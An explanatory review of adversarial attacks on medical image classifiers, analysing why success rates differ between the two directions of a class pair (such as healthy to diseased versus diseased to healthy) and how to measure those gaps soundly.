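# Why adversarial attacks succeed unevenly across class pairs in medical image classifiers

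## How a medical image classifier is attacked

In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) attacked a brain-scan classifier with image changes of one fixed strength. The attack flipped 83.4% of the classifier's meningioma predictions but only 33.9% of its glioma predictions. Because the attack used the same method for both tumours, the difference has to come from the classifier, the images, or how they interact.

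A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph and outputs a diagnosis from a fixed list. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which learn from images with known diagnoses. These networks can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to see. An adversarial attack is a method for finding such changes. The source class is the image's true class, and the target class is the wrong class the attack moves the image into, or tries to. Moving an image from class A to class B is often easier than moving one from B to A. In medicine, the two errors also have different consequences. A melanoma classified as a mole may go untreated, while the reverse error usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

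### The images and their classes

Experiments in this field draw on a small stock of image types, and the same class names keep coming back:

- Skin lesions: nevus (an ordinary mole), melanoma (a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells), basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer that seldom spreads) and dermatofibroma (a harmless fibrous lump).
- Retinal scans, made by optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the back of the eye in cross-section: normal, CNV (choroidal neovascularization, new blood vessels that leak fluid under the retina), DME (diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina) and drusen (deposits that appear early in age-related macular degeneration).
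- Chest X-rays: normal or pneumonia, sometimes with COVID-19 as a third class, or a list of up to 14 findings of which one patient may have several.
- Mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast: cancer or no cancer.
- Brain MRI: glioma (a cancer that grows from the brain's glial cells and infiltrates the tissue around it), meningioma (a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain), pituitary tumour and no tumour.
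- Tissue slides: microscope images of tissue samples, with nine classes in the collection that Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use.

Classes are seldom equal in size. Of the 7,000 skin images that Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) used for training in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, 4,689 show nevi and 76 show dermatofibromas. The list of classes can also differ between studies of the same images. *Efficient Variance Estimation for the Polytomous Discrimination Index* (2026) uses four classes for a public collection of 7,023 brain MRI images, whereas *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) merges the tumours and keeps only "healthy" and "tumor". Mistaking a glioma for a meningioma is therefore possible only under the four-class scheme.

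### From image to answer

A classifier's input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute one score for each class. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which each score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores add up to 1. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score. If a retinal scan scores 0.60 for CNV, 0.25 for DME, 0.10 for drusen and 0.05 for normal, the classifier outputs CNV. The output changes only if another class's score overtakes the score for CNV.

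With two classes, "diseased" has the higher score when its score exceeds 0.5. This cut-off is the decision threshold, and a hospital or researcher can set it elsewhere. Chest X-ray classifiers that look for several findings at once give each finding its own score and threshold, and the scores need not add up to 1. The answer is "normal" when no finding passes its threshold. Because "normal" has no score of its own, an attacker who wants that answer only has to push the findings' scores below their thresholds.

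An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Each class has a region of this space, containing all the points the classifier assigns to that class. The decision boundary is the surface between regions, where the two highest class scores tie. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Two neighbouring classes share a boundary, but images of one class may lie close to it while images of the other lie far away.

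### Perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change that carries an image across the boundary while staying within a size limit. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the general definition:

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\hat{x}$ the attacked image, $f_\theta$ the classifier with learned parameters $\theta$, and $y$ the true class. The distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is measured by $d$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed.

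Researchers measure that distance in three ways. The most common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. The total length, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The count, $\|\delta\|_0$, is the number of pixels that differ. These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. In a 224 by 224 greyscale image with brightness values from 0 to 255, shifting every pixel by 2 levels gives a total length of 448, while turning one black pixel white gives only 255. But the largest change to any single pixel is 2 levels in the first case and 255 in the second.

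Studies set the size of the allowed change in different ways, so two that report the same $\epsilon$ may have allowed quite different changes. Curl and colleagues use per-pixel budgets from 2/255, which they describe as nearly imperceptible, to 32/255, which is plainly visible. Hirano and colleagues set the budget as a share of the average size of an image, mostly 4% or 6%. For their chest X-rays, 4% is about 10 brightness levels per pixel. Raw MRI intensities have no absolute scale, so Pagonis and colleagues rescaled each scan by its own mean and standard deviation before attacking it. Their $\epsilon$ of 0.03 therefore means 3% of a standard deviation, not 3% of the range from black to white.

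### Attacks that follow the gradient

The quickest way to find a perturbation uses the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower some quantity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

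$L$ is the loss, which training reduces. It is low when the classifier gives the true class $y$ a high score. $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\operatorname{sign}$ keeps only the direction of each slope, $+1$ or $-1$. Every pixel with a nonzero slope therefore changes by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Their simplest case is a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change per pixel stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of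 equal magnitude, their typical effect is about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so for an image of 50,176 pixels the chosen direction is about 224 times as effective as a random one. Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over small changes to the input. The brain-scan classifier is consistent with this explanation, since random noise of the same strength flipped none of its predictions.

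One step can still go wrong. The slopes at the original image may no longer hold a little further on, and then FGSM misses a perturbation that exists well within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and computing the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. One step reads:

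$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ replaces the result with the nearest image within the budget. For a per-pixel budget, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

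Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from handwritten digits and small photographs, but on medical scans too, a failed PGD attack is stronger evidence of an image's resistance than a failed FGSM step. The glioma and meningioma figures come from FGSM, so part of the difference between them could in principle reflect how well a single step suits each tumour. Both methods remain in use, and *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* applies them to chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs.

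### One pixel, or one pattern for all images

Gradient attacks require access to the inside of the network. The one-pixel attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) needs only the class scores. It changes a single pixel by any amount. Tsai and colleagues count about 842 billion combinations of position and colour for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which is too many to try one by one. The attack therefore searches by differential evolution, a procedure that imitates breeding and selection.

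In the medical version, the search starts with 100 random candidates, each consisting of a position and a brightness or colour. It forms a new candidate by taking an existing one and adding half the difference between two others. It then compares the new candidate with an old one and keeps whichever does more damage to the classifier's answer. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if enough candidates succeed. Tsai and colleagues also let the search change two or three pixels. Because the search is random and limited, a failure does not prove that no suitable pixel exists.

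A universal perturbation sits at the other extreme. It touches nearly every pixel, and it is one fixed pattern that misleads the classifier on most images to which an attacker adds it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern $v$ that satisfies two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

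$\hat{k}(x)$ is the class the classifier predicts for image $x$, $\xi$ is the budget under the chosen measure $p$, and $\delta$ is here the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and works through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern does not change an image's predicted class, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and shrinks the sum to fit the budget if necessary. With a budget of 10 brightness levels per pixel, the resulting patterns changed the predictions of six photograph classifiers of that period on 78% to 94% of images not used to build the patterns. The new predictions were concentrated in a few classes.

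Hirano and colleagues applied the universal perturbation method to skin, retinal and chest images. They used FGSM for the inner step, which let them target a chosen class. Universal perturbations are useful for comparing classes because images of every source class receive exactly the same change.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack counts as successful if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack counts only if the classifier outputs one wrong class chosen beforehand. The formulas above are untargeted, since they push the image away from its true class $y$ and leave open where it lands. The targeted form of FGSM, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes among other variants, steps towards a chosen class $t$ by lowering the loss for that class:

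$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

When there are many classes, moving an image into a chosen wrong class is much harder than moving it into any wrong class. Su and colleagues tried to move small photographs into each of nine wrong classes by changing one pixel. Depending on the network, 64% to 73% of the images could be moved into at least one wrong class, but on average an image could be moved into only about two of the nine. Similarly, an untargeted attack on nevi shows how hard it is to move an image out of the nevus class. The image ends up in whichever wrong class the search finds first, so if that is basal cell carcinoma, the result doesn't show whether the attack could have moved the image into melanoma.

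When a classifier assigns each image to one of only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent. The scores $p_A$ and $p_B$ sum to 1, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the class in question. For an image of class A, the untargeted step raises $-\log p_A$, so it moves each pixel in the direction that lowers $p_A$. The targeted step lowers $-\log p_B$, so it moves each pixel in the direction that raises $p_B$. Because $p_B = 1 - p_A$, these directions are the same. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so it produces the same image either way, as does PGD from the same starting point. The brain-scan classifier had only two classes, glioma and meningioma, so its 83.4% is a rate from meningioma to glioma and its 33.9% a rate from glioma to meningioma, even though the attack was untargeted.

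### Edits that change the medical content

Unlike the attacks described so far, some attacks add or remove signs of disease, using generative networks that learn to produce realistic image content. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained one network to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and another to remove it from mammograms of cancer patients. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes inserting and removing lung tumours in three-dimensional CT scans. In that study, three radiologists who read a mix of 70 altered and 30 authentic scans diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an inserted tumour and judged 94% of those with a removed tumour to be healthy.

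These results concern a different problem, because a classifier that reports cancer after someone has painted a convincing tumour into the scan has arguably read the image correctly, even though it is wrong about the patient. Zhou and colleagues note that faint noise leaves the diagnostic content unchanged, so a radiologist may notice that the classifier's output does not fit the scan, whereas an edited scan can deceive both the radiologist and the classifier. Any difference in success between inserting and removing tumours also depends on the generative network, which may be better at erasing a tumour than at drawing one. That difference is therefore not direct evidence about the classifier's decision boundary, and pooling it with differences found under small perturbations would mix two separate causes.

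## Measuring how easily one class is turned into another

Researchers can lay out the results of an attack as a table with one row for each source class and one column for each target class. Each cell holds a directed success rate, the share of correctly classified images of the source class that the attack moves into the target class:

$$D_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{correctly classified images of }A\text{ that the attack moves into }B}{\text{all correctly classified images of }A}$$

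The direction gap is the difference between a cell and its mirror image across the diagonal, under the same attack and budget:

$$G_{A,B}=D_{A\to B}-D_{B\to A}$$

In the brain-scan study by Pagonis and colleagues, the gap from meningioma to glioma is 83.4 − 33.9 = 49.5 percentage points. A small gap doesn't mean that two classes are safe, because the gap is zero even when an attack turns each into the other 90% of the time.

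*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* uses "directional" to mean only that an attack is targeted. The attack's success rate fills one cell of the table, but measuring a gap also requires the cell with the two classes swapped.

### Leaving a class and entering it

Suppose that researchers run an untargeted attack on 100 correctly classified images from each of three skin classes. The numbers are invented:

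| Source class | Unchanged | To nevus | To melanoma | To basal cell carcinoma | Left the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 65 | – | 30 | 5 | 35% |
| Melanoma | 20 | 50 | – | 30 | 80% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 45 | 45 | 10 | – | 55% |
| Share of the other classes' images that enter | | 47.5% | 20% | 17.5% | |

Melanoma is the most fragile class because the attack causes 80% of its images to be classified as something else. Few images from the other classes are reclassified as melanoma. Nevus is the dominant class because most of its images are still classified correctly, and almost half of the images from the other classes are reclassified as nevus. The largest gap is from basal cell carcinoma to nevus (45 − 5 = 40 points), while melanoma has a gap of only 20 points towards each of the other two classes.

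A targeted attack makes one attempt per target class on each image and may succeed in several, so a row can add up to more than 100%. The rate of leaving is then the share of images that the attack can move into at least one wrong class.

Handwritten digits also differ in how easily attacks move images out of a class and into it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a digit classifier by turning two pixels at a time to full brightness, each time choosing a pair that raised the target class's score and lowered the others. They tried to turn each of 10,000 test images into all nine other digits, changing up to 14.5% of the 784 pixels, and about 97% of the attempts succeeded. Images of 1 and 7 were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were very hard to turn into 1 or 7. The reverse was true of 0 and 8, while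 9 was easy in both directions.

Part of this pattern may come from the attack, which could only add bright strokes. Added strokes can turn a 1 into something like an 8, but the attack can't erase parts of an 8 to make a 1. A gap therefore depends on the attack as well as the classifier.

### The smallest perturbation, hardness and adversarial distance

A directed success rate depends on the budget. To avoid choosing one, researchers can measure the smallest perturbation that moves each image $x$ into the target class $B$:

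$$\rho_B(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : f_\theta(x+\delta)=B\}$$

The average of $\rho_B$ over the images of class A then measures how hard it is to turn A into B. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) tabulates these averages for 100 class pairs. It also obtains a similar table by measuring only one representative image per class, but a single image can't show how much the images of a class differ. Any real attack gives only an upper limit on $\rho_B$, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

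For a perfect attack, the directed success rate at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of A's images with $\rho_B(x)\le\epsilon$. A curve of success rate against budget therefore gives more information than an average or the rate at one budget. The curves for the two directions can cross. Suppose half of A's images are close to B and the other half are far away, while all of B's images are at a medium distance from A. Then turning A into B is easier at a small budget, but turning B into A is easier at a larger one.

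Papernot and colleagues combined success and effort in a single number, the hardness of moving source class $s$ into target class $t$:

$$H(s,t)=\int_\tau \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\,d\tau\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(\tau_{k+1}-\tau_k)\,\frac{\varepsilon_{k+1}+\varepsilon_k}{2}$$

The researchers ran the attack under nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%. Each limit gave one success rate $\tau_k$ and one average share of pixels actually changed, $\varepsilon_k$. The sum in the formula approximates the area under the curve through these points.

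Hardness works well only if the attack succeeds at a similar rate on every class pair. If an attack has to change 10% of the pixels and never succeeds on more than 20% of the images, the area is at most 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. An attack in the opposite direction that changes 5% of the pixels and always succeeds gives an area of about 0.05, so the formula rates the easier direction as harder. This matters little for digits, where nearly all attempts succeeded, but it could mislead on a medical classifier if the attack often fails in one direction.

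Hardness also requires running the attack first. Papernot and colleagues wanted a measure that would predict the result for a single image $X$, and called it the adversarial distance:

$$A(X,t)=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[S(X,t)[i]>0\big]$$

$M$ is the number of pixels, and $S(X,t)[i]$ is positive if brightening pixel $i$ would raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the other classes. The formula gives the share of pixels that don't help the attacker. If 100 of 784 pixels help, the adversarial distance is 1 − 100/784 = 0.87, and values near 1 predict a difficult attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances formed much the same pattern as the hardness table. The measure counts helpful pixels but doesn't weight them by how much they help, so an image with a few very powerful pixels would look safer than it is. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve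 Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* uses "adversarial distance" differently, to mean the measured distance between two classes rather than a prediction.

A still simpler approach is to compare the classes directly. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses four measures of the distance between classes to identify target classes that an attack is likely to reach. An ordinary distance, such as the one between two classes' average images, is the same in both directions, so it can identify a vulnerable pair but cannot predict which class is easier to turn into the other.

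### The Class False Positive Score

Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, proposed a score for how strongly a class attracts other classes' images:

$$\mathrm{CFPS}(c_j)=\frac{|\{x_i : f_\theta(x_i)=c_j,\; y_i\neq c_j\}|}{|\{x_i : f_\theta(x_i)\neq y_i\}|}$$

The numerator counts the images that the classifier wrongly assigns to class $c_j$, and the denominator counts all its errors. In the skin example, the attack causes 35 + 80 + 55 = 170 errors, and in 95 of them the classifier predicts nevus. Nevus therefore scores 95/170 = 55.9%, melanoma 23.5% and basal cell carcinoma 20.6%.

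Medi and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Under a PGD attack, the classifiers recognised the fewest images of "deer", but they mislabelled more images as "cat" than as any other class. Measuring only how often each class is misclassified would not have revealed the errors' concentration in "cat".

The score divides by the number of errors, not the number of attempts, so it depends on how many images each class has. This doesn't distort scores on CIFAR-10, where classes are equal in size, but medical collections are usually unbalanced. If the skin example had 1,000 nevi instead of 100, with every rate in the table unchanged, the attack would make the classifier label 300 nevi as melanoma and 50 as basal cell carcinoma. Melanoma's score would rise from 23.5% to 63.9%, and nevus's score would fall to 19.6%.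 The class that appears dominant would change even though no image had become easier or harder to attack. Averaging the rates in each column, with equal weight for every source class, avoids this problem.

The formula that Medi and colleagues print for class-wise accuracy also needs caution. It adds the correctly recognised images of a class to the images of other classes that the classifier correctly keeps out, then divides by the size of the whole test set. For the 300 images in the example, it gives nevus the lowest accuracy, 57%, against 60% for melanoma, although nevi resist the attack best. This happens because the formula combines errors from images leaving a class with errors from images entering it, which the table lists separately.

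### How symmetric the tables are

In their one-pixel experiments, Su and colleagues mapped how many attacks succeeded from each source class to each target class for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The pairs differed widely. For example, it was much easier to turn a cat into a dog than into an automobile. But the maps were roughly symmetric, so a pair that was vulnerable in one direction was usually about as vulnerable in the other. This suggests that large gaps between the two directions are not the rule for every classifier. If they were, such a gap between two diseases would need no medical explanation.

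The symmetry had exceptions. In one network, called Network in Network, the attack easily turned ships into other classes but rarely turned other classes into ships. In another network, the exception was "deer". A second test used only images that the networks had classified correctly, and again the attack often turned ships into airplanes but seldom the reverse. Su and colleagues noted that these exceptions differed between networks. The images alone therefore can't explain them.

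Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, repeated the one-pixel attack on the same three types of network. They too found that some classes were hard to leave and some were hard to enter, and these classes again varied. For Network in Network, they name "truck" as hard both to leave and to enter. They also found "ship" hard to enter, but for a different network, VGG-16. So even the type of network doesn't seem to determine which class is the exception, although the two studies also differed in details of the search.

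Both sets of maps show counts of successful attacks rather than success rates. Su and colleagues used 300 images for the targeted attacks in their second test, or about 30 per class, so some of the exceptions may be due to chance.

### Errors that create or hide a gap

Dividing by successful attacks instead of all attempts can reverse which class change looks easier. Suppose an attack on 100 gliomas succeeds 10 times, with 9 of those images classified as meningiomas. On 100 meningiomas it succeeds 60 times, with 30 classified as gliomas and 30 as pituitary tumours. As a share of successes, glioma to meningioma looks easier than the reverse, at 90% against 50%. Only the share of attempts measures how easily the attack turns one class into the other, and by that measure glioma to meningioma is harder, at 9% against 30%.

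Another error is to count images that the classifier had already placed in the target class before the attack. If $R$ is the share of a source class in the target class afterwards and $b$ is the share that was there beforehand, the attack moved at most a share $R-b$ out of the $1-b$ that it could have moved, provided that the images already there stayed put. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

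If $R$ is 34% from class A to class B and 20% from B to A, the raw gap is 14 points. If the classifier already mistook 20% of A for B but only 2% of B for A, the corrected rates are 17.5% and 18.4%, which differ by less than one point. For two classes, the correction is exact if the attack moves no misclassified image back to its true class. With more classes, $1-b$ still includes images that the classifier had put into a third class, so it is better to exclude every misclassified image before the attack. Su and colleagues did so in their second test, and untargeted success fell from 64–73% to 23–32%. That test also used cleaner images and a shorter search, which probably explains a good part of the drop.

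Low accuracy before the attack can also make success rates misleading. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the medical images, and counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. When the attacker had full access to a convolutional network, the success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the allowed perturbation grew sixteenfold. They conclude that success is largely independent of perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that the networks were mostly wrong before the attack, since random guessing among nine tissue classes gives a wrong answer 89% of the time. Low accuracy in just one class is harder to spot. If a classifier recognises only 40 of 100 dermatofibromas, the rates for that class rest on 40 images, many of which it may have classified correctly by only a small margin.

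Comparing an untargeted success rate in one direction with a targeted rate in the other also produces a false gap, unless the classifier has only two classes. In the second test by Su and colleagues, the targeted attack succeeded in 4% to 6% of attempts and the untargeted attack on 23% to 35% of images. For VGG-16, Wang and colleagues report 23% for the targeted attack and 43% for the untargeted one. Differences of this size arise even when there is no asymmetry between classes.

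A perturbation budget that is too large hides the differences between class pairs. Papernot and colleagues first ran their attack on one image of each digit, with no limit on the number of pixels it could change, and succeeded for all 90 pairs. Differences appeared only once they set a limit. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) reports a similar result from a different method, which checks, for each image and target class, whether a mathematical guarantee rules out every perturbation within the budget. For a digit classifier with no special training, the guarantee failed for 100% of the images in every pair. After training for robustness, the failure rate ranged from 0.26% for turning a 1 into a 9 to about 10% for the most vulnerable pairs. These figures are upper limits on an attacker's success rate, because an image without a guarantee may still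 resist every actual attack.

Chest X-ray classifiers seem to have the same problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) list earlier studies in which attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, rates too high to show a gap between directions. Their own tests showed the opposite problem, an attack too weak for its budget. In one comparison, the share of images whose top diagnosis survived rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack cannot do worse with it. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. If an unfinished search stalls more often in one direction than in the other, it will create a gap that is mostly due to the attack rather than the classifier. Running the attack at several budgets,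 with enough steps at each, guards against both problems.

Small samples are the most common difficulty in medicine, where some classes have few images. Zero successes in 100 attempts do not prove that an attack is impossible. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so a rate of around 3% is still compatible with the result. With 20 attempts the limit rises to about 14%. Gaps are more uncertain still, because each combines the errors of two rates. The standard error is

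$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{A\to B}(1-D_{A\to B})}{n_A}+\frac{D_{B\to A}(1-D_{B\to A})}{n_B}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of images attacked. For rates of 40% and 30% on 50 images each, this comes to 9.5 points, and the 95% range for the gap runs from about −9 to +29 points. A table of ten classes also contains 45 pairs. Even if no real gap existed, about two of the 45 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, and a researcher who reports only the largest gap may well be reporting one of those.

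### Weighting directions by harm

All cells of the table count equally so far, although some errors do more harm than others. Zhang and Evans express such differences in a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of turning an image of class $j$ into class $k$. A zero means that the direction doesn't matter. They then compute a robust cost:

$$\text{robust cost}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_k C_{y_i k}\,v_{ik}}{\text{number of images in classes with at least one nonzero cost}}$$

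The value $v_{ik}$ is 1 if the guarantee fails for image $i$ and target class $k$, and 0 otherwise. If an attacker might move an image into several costly classes, the cost of each one is added, although a patient would receive only one wrong diagnosis at a time.

One of Zhang and Evans's experiments serves as a weighted test of whether digits are easier to change in one direction than the other. They imagined a forger altering the digits on a cheque, and set the cost of a change to the square of the difference between the two digits. One cost matrix counted only changes to a larger digit, and the other only changes to a smaller digit. For the same robustly trained classifier, the robust cost was 2.245 for upward changes and 3.344 for downward changes. Because the two matrices are mirror images and favour neither direction, the 49% difference reflects how the classifier treats the digits.

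In the skin example, suppose that a missed melanoma has a harm weight of 10, a basal cell carcinoma mistaken for a nevus 3, and a nevus mistaken for a melanoma 1. Multiplying these weights by the success rates gives 5.0, 1.35 and 0.3 per attacked image. The largest unweighted gap was from basal cell carcinoma to nevus, but with these weights melanoma to nevus is by far the more serious problem. The result depends heavily on the weights, which someone has to choose.

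Ghamizi and colleagues argue that chest X-rays need such weights even among diseases. Confusing two conditions that share a treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatments, but a success rate counts both errors equally. Their measure, RISK, bases its weights on how rarely two diagnoses occur together in a large collection of X-rays. When they aimed PGD at the unlikely combinations, only 2.7% of images kept their top diagnosis for one classifier, compared with 13.8% under an untargeted attack. None of the usual error measures tracked RISK, which supports their claim that success rates are incomplete.

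Rarity is a poor measure of harm, though, because two diseases may seldom occur together and still need similar care. Co-occurrence is also symmetric, so weights built from it provide no clinical basis for treating one direction of error, such as pneumothorax misread as infiltration, as worse than the reverse. Distinguishing the two directions is the main reason to use a cost matrix when studying gaps.

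Many discussions of medical attacks focus on diseased scans that the classifier calls normal. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, warns of malignant tumours made to look benign and chest X-rays altered to appear healthy. Treating only these errors as clinically important is reasonable when errors are accidental, because another test usually corrects a false alarm, but it is less convincing for deliberate attacks, where the attacker's motive determines which errors occur. A clinic that bills for unnecessary treatment, or a person making a false insurance claim, would profit from a healthy scan that the classifier calls diseased.

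The two concerns lead to different cost matrices. Zhang and Evans define cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the classifier. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) instead uses a zero for errors that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause. In the skin example, a hospital worried about missed cancers would look first at the 50% of melanomas that became nevi, while an insurer worried about fraud would look at the nevus row, where the attack turned 35% of harmless moles into cancers.

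## Healthy to diseased and diseased to healthy

Few studies report both of the errors that worry the hospital and the insurer: healthy images classified as diseased, and diseased images classified as healthy. The fullest measurements come from Tsai and colleagues, who in 2023 attacked several kinds of scan by changing one, two or three pixels. In three of their image collections, the attack changed the classification from healthy to diseased far more often than the reverse. An earlier experiment with edited mammograms found the opposite, and the few measurements from 2026 don't settle which error attacks cause more often.

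### Changing one to three pixels

The main classifier in the 2023 study was ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Tsai and colleagues took a version that had already learned from other images and trained it further on each collection, for up to 100 passes through the data or until it reached 95% accuracy. They then attacked 100 images per class. In the COVID-19 collection they attacked every diseased test image, 100 with pneumonia and 200 with COVID-19. These are the success rates:

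| Images and direction | Attack | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: normal to pneumonia | Only one wrong class | 64% | 66% | 70% |
| Chest X-rays: pneumonia to normal | Only one wrong class | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retinal scans: normal to any disease | Untargeted | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Retinal scans: CNV to normal | Targeted | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Retinal scans: DME to normal | Targeted | 0% | 0% | 1% |
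| Retinal scans: drusen to normal | Targeted | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| COVID-19 collection: normal to either disease | Untargeted | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| COVID-19 collection: pneumonia to normal | Targeted | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| COVID-19 collection: COVID-19 to normal | Targeted | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |

The pneumonia X-rays give the cleanest comparison because, with only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Attacks turned normal X-rays into "pneumonia" more often than the reverse, by 64 percentage points when they changed one pixel and 70 when they changed three. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and one picture in the paper shows a pneumonia X-ray that a single changed pixel turned into "normal", contradicting the reported 0%. Neither point makes much difference to the gap.

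A more serious doubt is that the 64% success rate may include X-rays the classifier had already misclassified. Before any attack, it recognised every pneumonia X-ray but only 65% of the normal ones. If the same proportion held for the 100 normal X-rays attacked, 35 of them were already classified as pneumonia. The corrected rate for one pixel would then be (64 − 35)/65, or about 45%, which is well below 64% but still far from zero.

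The retinal comparison is between an untargeted attack on normal scans and a targeted attack on diseased ones, so subtracting 3% from 62% does not give the gap between directions. The results do imply a minimum gap for at least one pair. The 62 successful attacks on 100 normal scans were divided among three diseases, so at least one disease was the result in 21 or more cases. An attack targeting that disease should succeed at least as often if its search is thorough. In the other direction, no disease could be turned into normal more than 3% of the time, so at least one of the three pairs has a gap of 18 points or more.

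Healthy images were easier to change in both the retinal and pneumonia collections. Normal was the largest class in the retinal collection, with 51,390 of 109,309 images, but the smaller class in the pneumonia collection, with 1,583 of 5,856.

The COVID-19 comparison has the same flaw, but here Tsai and colleagues also report which classes the normal X-rays were moved to. Of the 21 that changed class when one pixel was altered, 57% became COVID-19 and 43% pneumonia, or 12 and 9 images. The success rate from normal to COVID-19 is therefore at least 12%, against 1.5% for the reverse. This gap of 10.5 points has a 95% range of about 4 to 17 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For pneumonia the rates are at least 9% and 4%, and the gap has a range of about −2 to +12 points. Both gaps are probably underestimates, because an attack aimed at one disease might also have moved some of the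 images that went to the other. In this collection, the evidence that normal X-rays are easier to change is much stronger for COVID-19 than for pneumonia, although a different set of pneumonia X-rays produced the largest gap in the study.

Tsai and colleagues repeated the COVID-19 experiment with DenseNet121, a network in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers. The attack moved 16% to 18% of normal X-rays into a disease class, and it moved 4% to 7% of pneumonia X-rays and 1% to 2% of COVID-19 X-rays into normal. These rates rank in the same order as for ResNet50. However, there may be no gap between normal and pneumonia in the three-pixel attack, because the 16% of normal X-rays it moved were split between two diseases, and the share moved into pneumonia alone may be close to the 7% of pneumonia X-rays moved into normal.

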